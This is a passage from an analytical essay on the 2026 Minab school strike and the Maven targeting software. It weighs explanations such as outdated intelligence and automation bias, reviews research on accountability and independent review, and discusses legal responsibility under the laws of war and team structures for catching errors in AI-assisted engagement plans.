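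Haste explains the failures of the last days better than the earlier ones. The military had seven years to act on the analyst's note, and for most of that time nobody was planning 1,000 strikes a day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. A shortage of specialists would help explain why old entries piled up in peacetime as well as in the rush before the war.

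Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Erfan, who reports this second-hand, does not say how many people expected this or whether they checked less as a result. If the account is accurate, these staff made an omission error like those Skitka's students made.

The claim is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the databases did issue warnings. Perhaps the warnings did not appear on the screens these staff used. The staff may also have expected Maven to do more than report a file's age, for instance to detect that a supposed naval facility had a playground.

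### Human error or too much trust in Maven

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered the intelligence and maintained the target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared the satellite images or searched the internet. Reuters reported that the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for using such tools, but it doesn't show that the military had asked software to make these checks. Software that relies on the official database instead will repeat the database's mistakes.

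Officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave the software a larger role. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, they listed heavy reliance on AI among several failures, along with outdated intelligence, the wrong classification and compressed timelines. EconoTimes goes further, saying Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. That could mean that Maven found the site itself, or only that it ranked an entry analysts had put on the list years before. The second seems more likely for a long-listed fixed target, but the available accounts don't establish which happened.

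Palantir, which makes Maven, denied that the software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If staff expected Maven to find deficiencies while Palantir considered that the military's job, each side could have left the check to the other.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, since US policy reserves that decision for commanders. But a person would also have made that decision if everyone had followed Maven's recommendation without checking it, so his remark doesn't show which explanation is correct.

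A third explanation is that political choices were to blame. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. CNN's account of pressure from above supports part of this, because people told to produce targets quickly have less reason to update old ones.

These explanations conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they concern different years. The failure to correct the record is the most likely main cause. If someone had entered the analyst's discovery in 2019, the site should have come off the list before Maven, the cuts or the wartime rush could matter. The later failures explain why nobody corrected the error afterwards. They also matter more for future strikes, since any large database will contain some wrong entries and commanders can't know in advance which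 ones.

### Diffusion of responsibility or a shared blind spot

The wrong label is the clearest example in this case of a shared blind spot. Evidence of the school existed, but people didn't look where it was. More reviewers with the same file would probably have added almost nothing, while one person with recent pictures or a search engine might have found the school.

Diffusion of responsibility is harder to establish. The analyst may have recorded the change in 2019 and assumed that somebody else would update the target database, but may also have lacked permission to edit it or have warned colleagues who did nothing. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth in July asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns. The answer would help show whether the analyst left the job to others or had no way to do it.

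Kaine also wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The repeated approvals are consistent with the loss of care that Cymek and Manzey found in second checkers, but careful reviewers using the same wrong file would have approved the school just as often. Logs of which sources each reviewer opened could help distinguish these explanations, but the Pentagon has not released any.

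The bypassed warnings don't fit either description well. Commanders who know that intelligence is old and proceed anyway are accepting a risk, not overlooking it. Diffusion of responsibility might still have played a part if each commander expected someone lower down to update the files before the attack, but CNN's sources describe a deliberate decision to save time, which suggests otherwise.

The claim that people expected Maven to flag old intelligence comes closest to diffusion of responsibility, with the software in the place of a colleague, but it has the least support. The cuts to civilian-harm staff are another kind of failure, because they removed reviewers rather than leading them to make less effort or defer to others.

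### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

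Public information is probably the most valuable addition because it gives reviewers evidence from outside the official database. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the database with services such as Google Maps. A person could then check any mismatch. This could have worked at Minab if the service listed the school. It would have helped less with the invented flour merchant, whose rented building might not appear on any public map.

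Better detection will also create more work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and the software flags nine of them along with 10% of the valid targets. Analysts would receive 108 flags, of which only one in twelve would be a real error. At half an hour each, they would need 54 hours to examine them all. Commanders in a hurry could bypass these flags, as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings, and would feel justified because most flags would be false alarms.

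The changes could also make people less careful. At Minab, some staff may have relied on a check that Maven did not perform. Maven now performs one, so relying on it is more reasonable, but reviewers may miss more of the errors it fails to flag, as the students who followed the robot Panda did. The published descriptions of the upgrade give no figures for missed errors or false alarms, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether people and software together now perform better.

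Central Command has also limited what its own staff can learn from the strike. Cohen reports that the command restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers while commanders were still attacking Iran. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, study all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and that agencies with a possible role in the strike should not conduct it. This objection is reasonable, since the DIA manages the databases that held the error, but it doesn't explain why other officers who select targets could not see the lessons from the interviews.

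Maven still can't correct the official databases. An analyst who receives a flag may be able to stop one strike, but the wrong entry will remain for the next planner unless someone also changes the record, which is the step that failed after 2019.

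## Whether being held accountable improves checking

The Minab investigation may identify the people who did not correct the school's wrong label. If they had expected to explain their decisions, they might have looked at the building again. Proposals to hold reviewers accountable for a machine's errors depend partly on the hope that accountability will make them check more carefully, which is a separate question from whom to blame.

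Felt accountability is a person's expectation of having to explain a decision. It can prevent a wrong strike only if it changes what the person does before signing. A court or disciplinary board decides legal answerability afterwards. Either can exist without the other, since an officer who never thinks about courts may still be answerable, and an analyst may worry for weeks about a plan no court will ever examine.

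### Expecting to explain a decision

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of feeling accountable in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using simulated flights with an automated aid. Some participants expected to have to justify their strategies and results afterwards. Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that greater accountability reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall performance. Judging by the error rates in the earlier solo experiment, there was plenty of room for improvement.

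As *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises it, accountability helped when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer who answers mainly for how quickly plans move would not have that reason to look for errors.

Simply telling people that they are responsible seems to do much less. Skitka reports that participants left the monitoring to the aid even after they were told in training that they were primarily responsible for every decision. Kupfer and colleagues asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They reminded one group that the decision was its responsibility, told another that the system could make errors, and gave a third only general information. The group told about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but the group reminded of its responsibility did not. People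 who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

These results are compatible with Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's. People can ignore a reminder without consequence, but they may be embarrassed in an interview. A warning about errors also gives them something to look for. The hiring task was very different from targeting, though, and a reminder might work better on someone deciding whether to bomb a warehouse.

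*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports the experiment closest to a military task. In it, 52 students performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the weaker aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. With only about 13 students in each combination of conditions, any remaining difference may have been too small to detect. The aids were also wrong so often that anyone paying attention had reason to check. Software that is wrong once in 50 plans gives a reviewer much less practice at finding its mistakes.

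#### The airline pilots

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers published a simulator study of professional pilots who normally flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling the pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

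Perhaps the instruction added little because airline pilots are already accountable for their passengers' lives. Officers who approve strikes probably resemble pilots more than students. The instruction may also have produced a modest benefit that the study did not detect.

The second finding is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable improves checking. The researchers chose which pilots received the instruction but not which ones felt accountable, so the pilots who did may have differed from the rest in many ways. Suppose half of all pilots are careful by temperament and miss 20% of errors, while the others miss 60%. If 80% of the careful pilots and only 20% of the others say they feel accountable, then pilots who feel accountable will miss 28% of errors and those who don't will miss 52%, even though the feeling itself has no effect in this example.

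Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a pilot who has just checked every instrument can comfortably say he felt accountable. And the researchers ran the analysis post hoc, after the main comparison, which makes a chance pattern more likely.

A small experiment found the reverse, a change in behaviour without a measurable change in feeling. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a resource-management game with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions, and the other half thought that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared with the partner and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. That question may have measured confidence more than accountability, and sharing resources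 is a very different task from catching errors.

*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* describes an experiment of the same size and design in which, according to its summary, the accountable participants also took more time. A headquarters that wants the benefit may therefore have to accept slower reviews. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last. Most experiments are short, whereas a legal adviser might approve plans every day for a year without being asked about any of them.

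### When people protect themselves instead

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999. In Wilkins's summary, accountability helped people most when they learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and when they didn't know their audience's views. Someone who can't guess what the audience wants has to anticipate several kinds of objection.

Lerner and Tetlock also reported that people who know the audience's opinion tend to move toward it, while people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. People tend to think better when they must answer for how they reached a decision than when they must answer only for how it turned out.

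Those conditions are hard to meet in a headquarters. The reviewers of the warehouse plan know that the commander wants a strike at 02:40, so having to explain themselves to him could make them more agreeable instead of more careful. If there is an investigation after the strike, investigators will be questioning people who have already signed. The prospect of an investigation might still improve checking beforehand, but only if reviewers expect investigators to examine how they worked, including on plans that seem to have gone well.

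Even honest explanations can mislead investigators. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An analyst could sincerely recall seeing rockets in an image that showed only lorries. A log of what she opened would be a useful check on her memory.

Accountability might even increase reliance on software. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla hypothesize that managers may expect the people who hold them accountable to value an algorithm's objectivity. They also hypothesize that accountability could reduce reliance, because people who are thinking critically may dwell on the algorithm's imperfections. If the first hypothesis holds in targeting, a reviewer may find "the system recommended it" easier to defend than a refusal based on one odd photograph of a baker's van.

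How a headquarters rewards checking also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance on AI advice and improved the joint performance of people and AI, while static incentives led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of performance. Rewarding analysts for every objection might similarly encourage them to raise minor ones, such as objections to spelling and map symbols.

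### Who has the legal duty to check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm.

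The wording is plural, so the duty doesn't simply pass to whoever signs last. In the warehouse case, the commander decides on the attack and the fires officer helps to plan it. It is more debatable whether the analyst also "plans" the attack by certifying the target. The article separately requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that this obligation covers only people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack.

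The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances at the time. A commander with a day to spare may have to order a new photograph, while one whose troops are under fire may not have to. A failure to verify can violate these rules without making anyone criminally liable, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge.

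Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. It gives them a duty to advise but no power to approve or forbid a strike. A lawyer who gives honest but mistaken advice doesn't take over the commander's duty, but one who knowingly helps with an unlawful attack could be prosecuted as an accessory, like anyone else.

#### Command responsibility

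Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, superiors can be liable if they knew of the crime or had information that should have alerted them to it. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, extends liability to military commanders who "should have known".

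Scharf and Bazzy (2026) explain in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that commanders must also look for reasonably available information and may not rely unreasonably on assurances from subordinates. Three signatures are therefore a weak excuse for a commander who had reason to doubt them. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders at Minab had explicit warnings that their intelligence was out of date, whereas the commander in the warehouse example had no such warnings.

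But the doctrine requires a crime, and knowing that intelligence is old is different from knowing that a subordinate is about to commit one. If every reviewer sincerely believes the flour store is a depot, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible. The investigators of the Kunduz attack reasoned similarly. The doctrine therefore offers little help with the mistakes that redundant review is supposed to catch.

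### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, allowing for ignorance and compulsion where these were real excuses. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how little that person may have known or controlled. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats people who objected the same as people who caused the harm.

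In the warehouse case, this means asking different things of each person. The analyst could have looked at the date on the record, and ignorance is less of an excuse when a quick check would have removed it. The fires officer may have had no reason to doubt the target, unless he noticed the van. The person who set the age warning at eighteen months never saw the plan but made the mistake easier.

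People can also blame the wrong person. M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) draws on accidents such as the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner in the Atlantic.

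The Patriot operators of 2003 could easily have ended up in this position, since Cummings writes that they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name from Lavender could be in it too, if his superiors set the pace and approved the procedure. For that reason, Scharf and Bazzy object to holding only the analysts accountable.

The military accidents described earlier don't follow one pattern, however. Many people were blamed after Kunduz and nobody was after Kabul, so Elish's idea is more useful as a warning than as a prediction.

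Cummings focuses more on how people feel before they act, and argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that distances users from the consequences of their actions. Part of her evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which about 35% of participants refused to continue giving electric shocks to someone in another room, compared with 70% when the victim was close by. Milgram varied distance but did not test decision software, so his results are at best suggestive about targeting screens.

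### Treating software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt command responsibility by treating decision support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to make sure the software is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to prevent crimes would mean monitoring the software and being able to override it. Courts would still punish people, since imprisoning a program would be meaningless.

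They would also count more people as commanders. Developers, procurement officers and operators all shape what the software recommends, so each could be liable for the part they control. This addresses a weakness in blaming only the last person to click. It could also hold someone liable for approving a system they knew got one in ten identifications wrong.

Their other proposal is to treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and prosecute as accessories those who used or supplied it despite known or foreseeable risks. An accessory contributes to a crime without carrying it out. They base the proposal on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on a village.

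Some scholars would go further and impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject this for crimes this serious. It would also require a new treaty and changes to the Rome Statute, and they worry that governments might use the negotiations to weaken existing protections.

Both of Scharf and Bazzy's proposals face serious legal objections. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, but they accept that software has no intent, so it is unclear what crime the "digital subordinate" has committed. The Rome Statute also bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. Finally, a commander must have effective control over those who do wrong, and a procurement officer who bought a program three years ago can't stop a strike tonight.

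The comparison with Katanga is also strained. He knowingly helped a group that was planning to commit crimes, whereas a targeting staff that makes an honest mistake shares no criminal purpose. The court's judges have generally required near certainty about the consequences, while Scharf and Bazzy would accept knowledge of a serious risk. Their approach could work against commanders who kept using a review procedure they knew was ineffective, but it fits the warehouse case poorly because nobody involved knew that anything was wrong.

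Scharf and Bazzy argue that accessory liability would stop people from deliberately staying ignorant of how a system works. But if liability depends on what someone knew, people have an incentive not to ask. A "should have known" standard reduces that incentive, but it also comes closer to punishing carelessness as a war crime.

Armed forces could adopt the useful part of the analogy without waiting for a court. A commander would normally ask how reliable a new analyst was and what kinds of mistakes she made, and could ask the same about the software. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, published a more practical proposal, in which legal officers ask the commander a short list of questions before an AI-recommended strike. One is whether evidence that doesn't come from the AI shows that the target is lawful.

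### Whether one accountable commander would solve the problem

One argument for naming a single accountable person is that they have nobody else to leave the job to, like a person acting alone in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma. To limit social loafing, Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. If one person aboard the AWACS in 1994 had known that the helicopters were his job, he might have prevented the attack.

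However, most chains of approval already have an accountable commander. If this were enough to keep the other reviewers alert, diffusion of responsibility should be rare in these chains.

Emphasizing the commander's accountability could improve his checking but weaken everyone else's. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch 40% of wrong plans, so that together they catch 78%. One of them, the commander, then learns that he alone will answer for mistakes, and his rate rises to 70%. If the other two relax and catch only 20% each, the team catches 81%, a small improvement. If they fall to 10% each, the team catches 76%, which is worse than before.

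Nobody appears to have measured this effect in a headquarters, and the numbers here are invented. But second checkers in Cymek and Manzey's experiment relaxed when they followed a nearly faultless colleague, and an analyst might do the same when she knows that a worried commander will recheck everything. Cymek's individual feedback avoided the problem by making each partner expect an evaluation. Holding the commander accountable therefore seems more likely to improve checking if the others still have to answer for their own parts of the plan.

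Accountability also does not give commanders more time to check. A commander who spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 plans would need about 167 hours, or a week without sleep. The Cove describes a faster decision, in which a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The proposed list has five questions, which leaves the legal officer six seconds for each question and its answer. A conscientious officer might refuse to approve anything under those conditions, and the article notes that officers can do so, but refusing every rushed plan would also stop some lawful and urgently needed attacks.

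Missing information is a harder obstacle. Fear of a trial may make the commander read the warehouse file twice, but he will read "rocket depot, active" both times. Accountability can help only if it leads him to look outside the file, such as by asking when someone last photographed the building or by sending a drone to watch it for a night. He needs a reason to suspect the file is wrong, or a rule that makes him look anyway, and he needs an available drone.

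## Team structures that make review more independent

A headquarters can arrange its reviews so that someone always looks outside the warehouse file, even when nobody feels uneasy about it. It can also make it harder for reviewers to copy the machine's conclusions or each other's.

Suppose software drafts 10,000 plans, 500 of which are flawed, and three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If the reviewers are highly dependent, as nuclear engineers define the term, an average of 36 flawed plans pass all three and become wrong strikes, compared with 4 if the reviewers are independent.

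Independence also causes more delay. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of sound plans, and one objection is enough to hold a plan, three independent reviewers hold about 14% of sound plans, or 13 to 14 of the 95. Highly dependent reviewers would hold about 9, because they tend to object to the same plans. The independent team therefore causes about 14 extra delays for each additional flawed plan it stops. That seems worthwhile when the target is a warehouse, but not when it is a rocket crew about to fire.

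### Blind review

In a blind review of the warehouse, the analyst would get the images, the phone traffic and the coordinates without the label "rocket depot, active". She would write down what she thinks the building is before opening the software's plan, and later reviewers would do the same before seeing her answer.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. An apparent AI system gave the right verdict on two cases and the wrong one on the third. Among people who judged the third case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first.

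The people who had judged first then saw the wrong verdict and could confirm or change their own answer. Only 43% of them gave the right answer at this step, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing down an answer mostly protected people's judgement until they saw the machine's. A headquarters would therefore need to keep the first answer on record and send any disagreement to somebody else, because a reviewer who has to settle it alone may adopt the machine's answer.

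Blind review also loses some of the benefit of good software. On the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who saw its verdict before judging got both correct, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it.

The evidence for hiding a colleague's verdict is weaker. Some English breast-screening centres hide the first radiologist's decision from the second, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared results for 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made no difference. This is discouraging for plan review, because the most dangerous verdict to copy there is an approval, which is equivalent to an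 all-clear.

The centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second found about as many cancers as the others, but centres chose their own practice and may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs detected 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%, though blinding also led to more biopsies on healthy women. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves, so blinding can fail in practice.

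The closest military evidence comes from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the cadets seven to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. They followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for civilians of similar age and education.

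Committing to an answer before seeing AI advice may also make people hold on to their mistakes. In one experiment, cadets kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in 229 cases, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 20. But every cadet worked alone and answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped or how a team would behave.

### Different sources for different reviewers

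A team can catch an error in a shared record only if at least one reviewer checks a different source. The analyst could work from the database record while the fires officer gets a new satellite image and the legal adviser searches maps and business listings for the address.

In the 100-plan example, suppose one of the five flaws is an outdated entry in a database that all three reviewers use. Even if they judge independently, an average of 1.03 flawed plans get through, almost entirely because all three reviewers miss the outdated entry. If one reviewer gets outside evidence and catches such entries 60% of the time, the average falls to 0.43. This reduction is almost twice as large as the one from making highly dependent reviewers of a shared file fully independent.

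Support for this structure is mostly indirect. It comes from that arithmetic, from cases such as Minab, and from Bakx's Apache pilots, who could correct each other because they were looking at different things. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives different sources to different reviewers of military plans.

New evidence takes scarce resources to collect. A drone that watches one warehouse all night can't watch another, so a staff planning 1,000 strikes would have to ration surveillance, perhaps by starting with fixed targets that have the oldest records. Public sources are easier to get, but an enemy can plant false information in them. Two sources may also share an origin, for instance if a commercial map copied its labels from the same old survey that the database used.

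The outside evidence also has to reach the other reviewers. People in a meeting often discuss what they all know and never mention what only one of them has seen. A fires officer who notices a baker's van in the new picture may not realise that it matters to the lawyer. One remedy is to have every reviewer, including specialists in unrelated subjects such as fuzes, write a sentence on what their own source shows about the building's use.

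### Dissenters, red teams and civilian-harm cells

Someone who argues against a plan can make colleagues reconsider it even if the objection turns out to be wrong. A commander can assign a devil's advocate, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by Nemeth in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. The researchers had written all the other members' arguments in advance. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher award than the rest, either sincerely or because the experimenter had supposedly asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both conditions. Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while those who faced a sincere dissenter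 were led to consider other possibilities.

In a later experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. Sincere dissent did better than three versions of the devil's advocate. In one version, participants knew that the advocate held the assigned view, so the role itself seems to weaken an argument.

Neither experiment measured how many errors people caught. A commander also can't order anyone to have sincere doubts, and in the warehouse case nobody has any, so an assigned critic may be the only one available.

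Assigned criticism may still help with a plan's assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectic inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing sets of assumptions. In a planning task with 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectic inquiry, but took longer to plan. This is encouraging for engagement plans that rest on assumptions such as "the depot is still active", but the study doesn't show how either method compares with ordinary discussion.

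Nemeth prefers a more demanding exercise. In an interview for *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* in Behavioral Scientist, she describes an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then defend it under questioning. Staff reviewing engagement plans could do this for a few major fixed targets, but not for a vehicle that will be gone in ten minutes.

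#### AI critics

Chiang and colleagues designed their devil's advocate for groups that already receive AI advice. The later *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a model to identify the job applicant a group prefers, choose a rival and argue for that person in at most 75 words, without inventing facts. An AI critic limited to the targeting database could likewise point out that the warehouse record is fourteen months old, but it would have no information about the flour merchant.

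An AI might also help a junior officer who is afraid to object. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

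The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The private channel increased the juniors' participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues studied people's experience rather than the accuracy of their decisions, so we don't know whether either approach helps teams catch errors. In an interview for a related study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior valued the AI because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion", while another thought it wasn't worth the mental effort if the decision stayed the same.

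#### Teams whose job is to object

Objecting is a normal part of the job for members of a red team or a civilian-harm cell, which should make it socially easier. They can also use their own sources. The inspector general who reviewed the Kabul strike noted that the operation had no red team. Both kinds of team exist in armed forces, but nobody appears to have published how many errors they catch or how many sound plans they delay. They take trained people away from other work, and a red team that sits beside the planners for months may come to share their assumptions.

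### Planted test errors

Airports have a method that could partly address the lack of feedback in targeting. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes X-ray machines that sometimes insert an artificial image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get a message if they don't react to the planted threat in time. They also get one when they find a planted threat or raise an alarm on a bag that contained no planted threat.

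Many airports measure how well screeners detect threats by inserting fake threats into X-ray images, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. A headquarters could similarly plant plans with wrong coordinates, unsuitable fuzes or old records. Reviewers would get the individual feedback that improved checking in Cymek's experiments, and commanders would learn how often each reviewer misses a planted error.

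Planting errors also gives reviewers more reason to look, because flawed plans become less rare. If one real plan in 500 is wrong, a reviewer could work for weeks without seeing a flaw. Planting one error in every 50 plans would make flawed plans about eleven times as common. But reviewers might also start to treat every oddity as a test.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes weeks. A reviewer who sees 40 plans a day would see 20 planted errors in 25 working days. If the reviewer caught 16 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. A commander could use that result to spot a serious problem but not to rank good reviewers.

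The tests also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. Planting a mistyped coordinate is easier than creating a convincing outdated record along with public evidence that contradicts it. A staff that plants only easy errors would learn little about the kind of error that killed children in Minab.

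An engagement plan planted to test reviewers could kill somebody if it were sent out as a real one, unlike the planted bomb in an airport screening test, which is only a picture. The staff would have to make sure that no aircraft or battery could ever receive the plan.

The idea has a partly military origin. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. There appears to be no public test of it on people who review engagement plans.

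### Authority to stop a plan, with crew training

A headquarters could let any reviewer, including the most junior analyst, put a plan on hold. Formal authority may not be enough, since a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots ignored an officer who had it. Armed forces could therefore combine this rule with crew resource management, which trains crews to speak up, listen and use everyone's knowledge.

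In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe how crew resource management training developed. In the 1970s, mechanical failures became rare and crew mistakes began to account for most airliner accidents. One aircraft ran out of fuel, and another crashed while a faulty landing-gear light distracted its crew. Early courses borrowed personality tests and leadership lessons from business schools, and pilots disliked them. Airlines later switched to teaching specific behaviours that instructors could watch and grade in a simulator.

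In one such routine, a pilot announces an action before taking it, a colleague checks it, and both watch the result. An analyst could similarly say, "I'm treating this as an active depot because of a record from fourteen months ago. Does anyone have anything newer?" Unlike the bias training in Skitka's experiment, which warned people about a mistake, this routine gives them a way to guard against it every time.

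Shively and colleagues say that military aviation units began using the training in the 1990s, so it is more familiar to armed forces than most of the other structures. They do not report how many errors it prevents, and success in a cockpit would not prove that it works for plan approval.

Reviewers also need an easy way to stop a plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If reviewers can approve a plan with one click but must write a two-page memo to object, some will not raise their doubts.

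A Dutch-style cancer screening system, in which a second reader doesn't see the first reader's result and can recall a woman without the first reader's agreement, gives an idea of how many false alarms independent review can add. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader recalled 2,928 of 99,013 cases and found 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers. About one in seven of the second reader's extra recalls revealed a cancer, compared with about one in five of the first reader's recalls.

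A commander could reduce the delays by having an experienced officer recheck every held plan, but that officer could let flawed plans through. If the officer releases 10% of the flawed plans that three independent reviewers have stopped, the number of flawed plans that go ahead in the 100-plan example rises from 0.04 to 0.54. That is worse than the 0.36 from highly dependent reviewers whose objections are final. An officer should therefore need new evidence to overrule an objection.

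### Limits on plans per reviewer

Time pressure can cancel the benefit of independence. If rushing raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 40%, three independent reviewers let through an average of 0.32 flawed plans in the 100-plan example, almost as many as highly dependent reviewers let through when they have enough time. A cap on the number of plans per shift, or a minimum time for each plan, would protect against this.

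Airport screening provides some evidence on fatigue. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month field study of working time and workload. According to a vendor's summary, 2M Technology's *5 Statistics on X-ray Baggage Screening*, screeners' accuracy began to decline after 45 minutes. Reading a target folder is less repetitive than watching bags go by, so a team could use 45 minutes as a starting point for a trial rather than as a fixed limit.

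Staffing is the main obstacle. If each of 1,000 daily plans needs four ten-minute sign-offs, review takes about 667 hours a day. If reviewers rest for a quarter of each eight-hour shift, the headquarters needs about 111 of them. With fewer reviewers, it has to strike fewer targets, shorten each review or drop some sign-offs.

Dropping sign-offs may be the best of these choices if the remaining reviewers get more time and better sources. Two careful sign-offs on every plan would need only 56 people. But a cap also gives commanders a reason to evade it, for example by counting ten linked strikes as one plan. No published trial appears to have tested such limits with targeting staff.

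### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI model can read every plan, doesn't get tired and costs little. Central Command's changes to Maven already include automated re-examination of the intelligence behind a target. The value of a second model depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.
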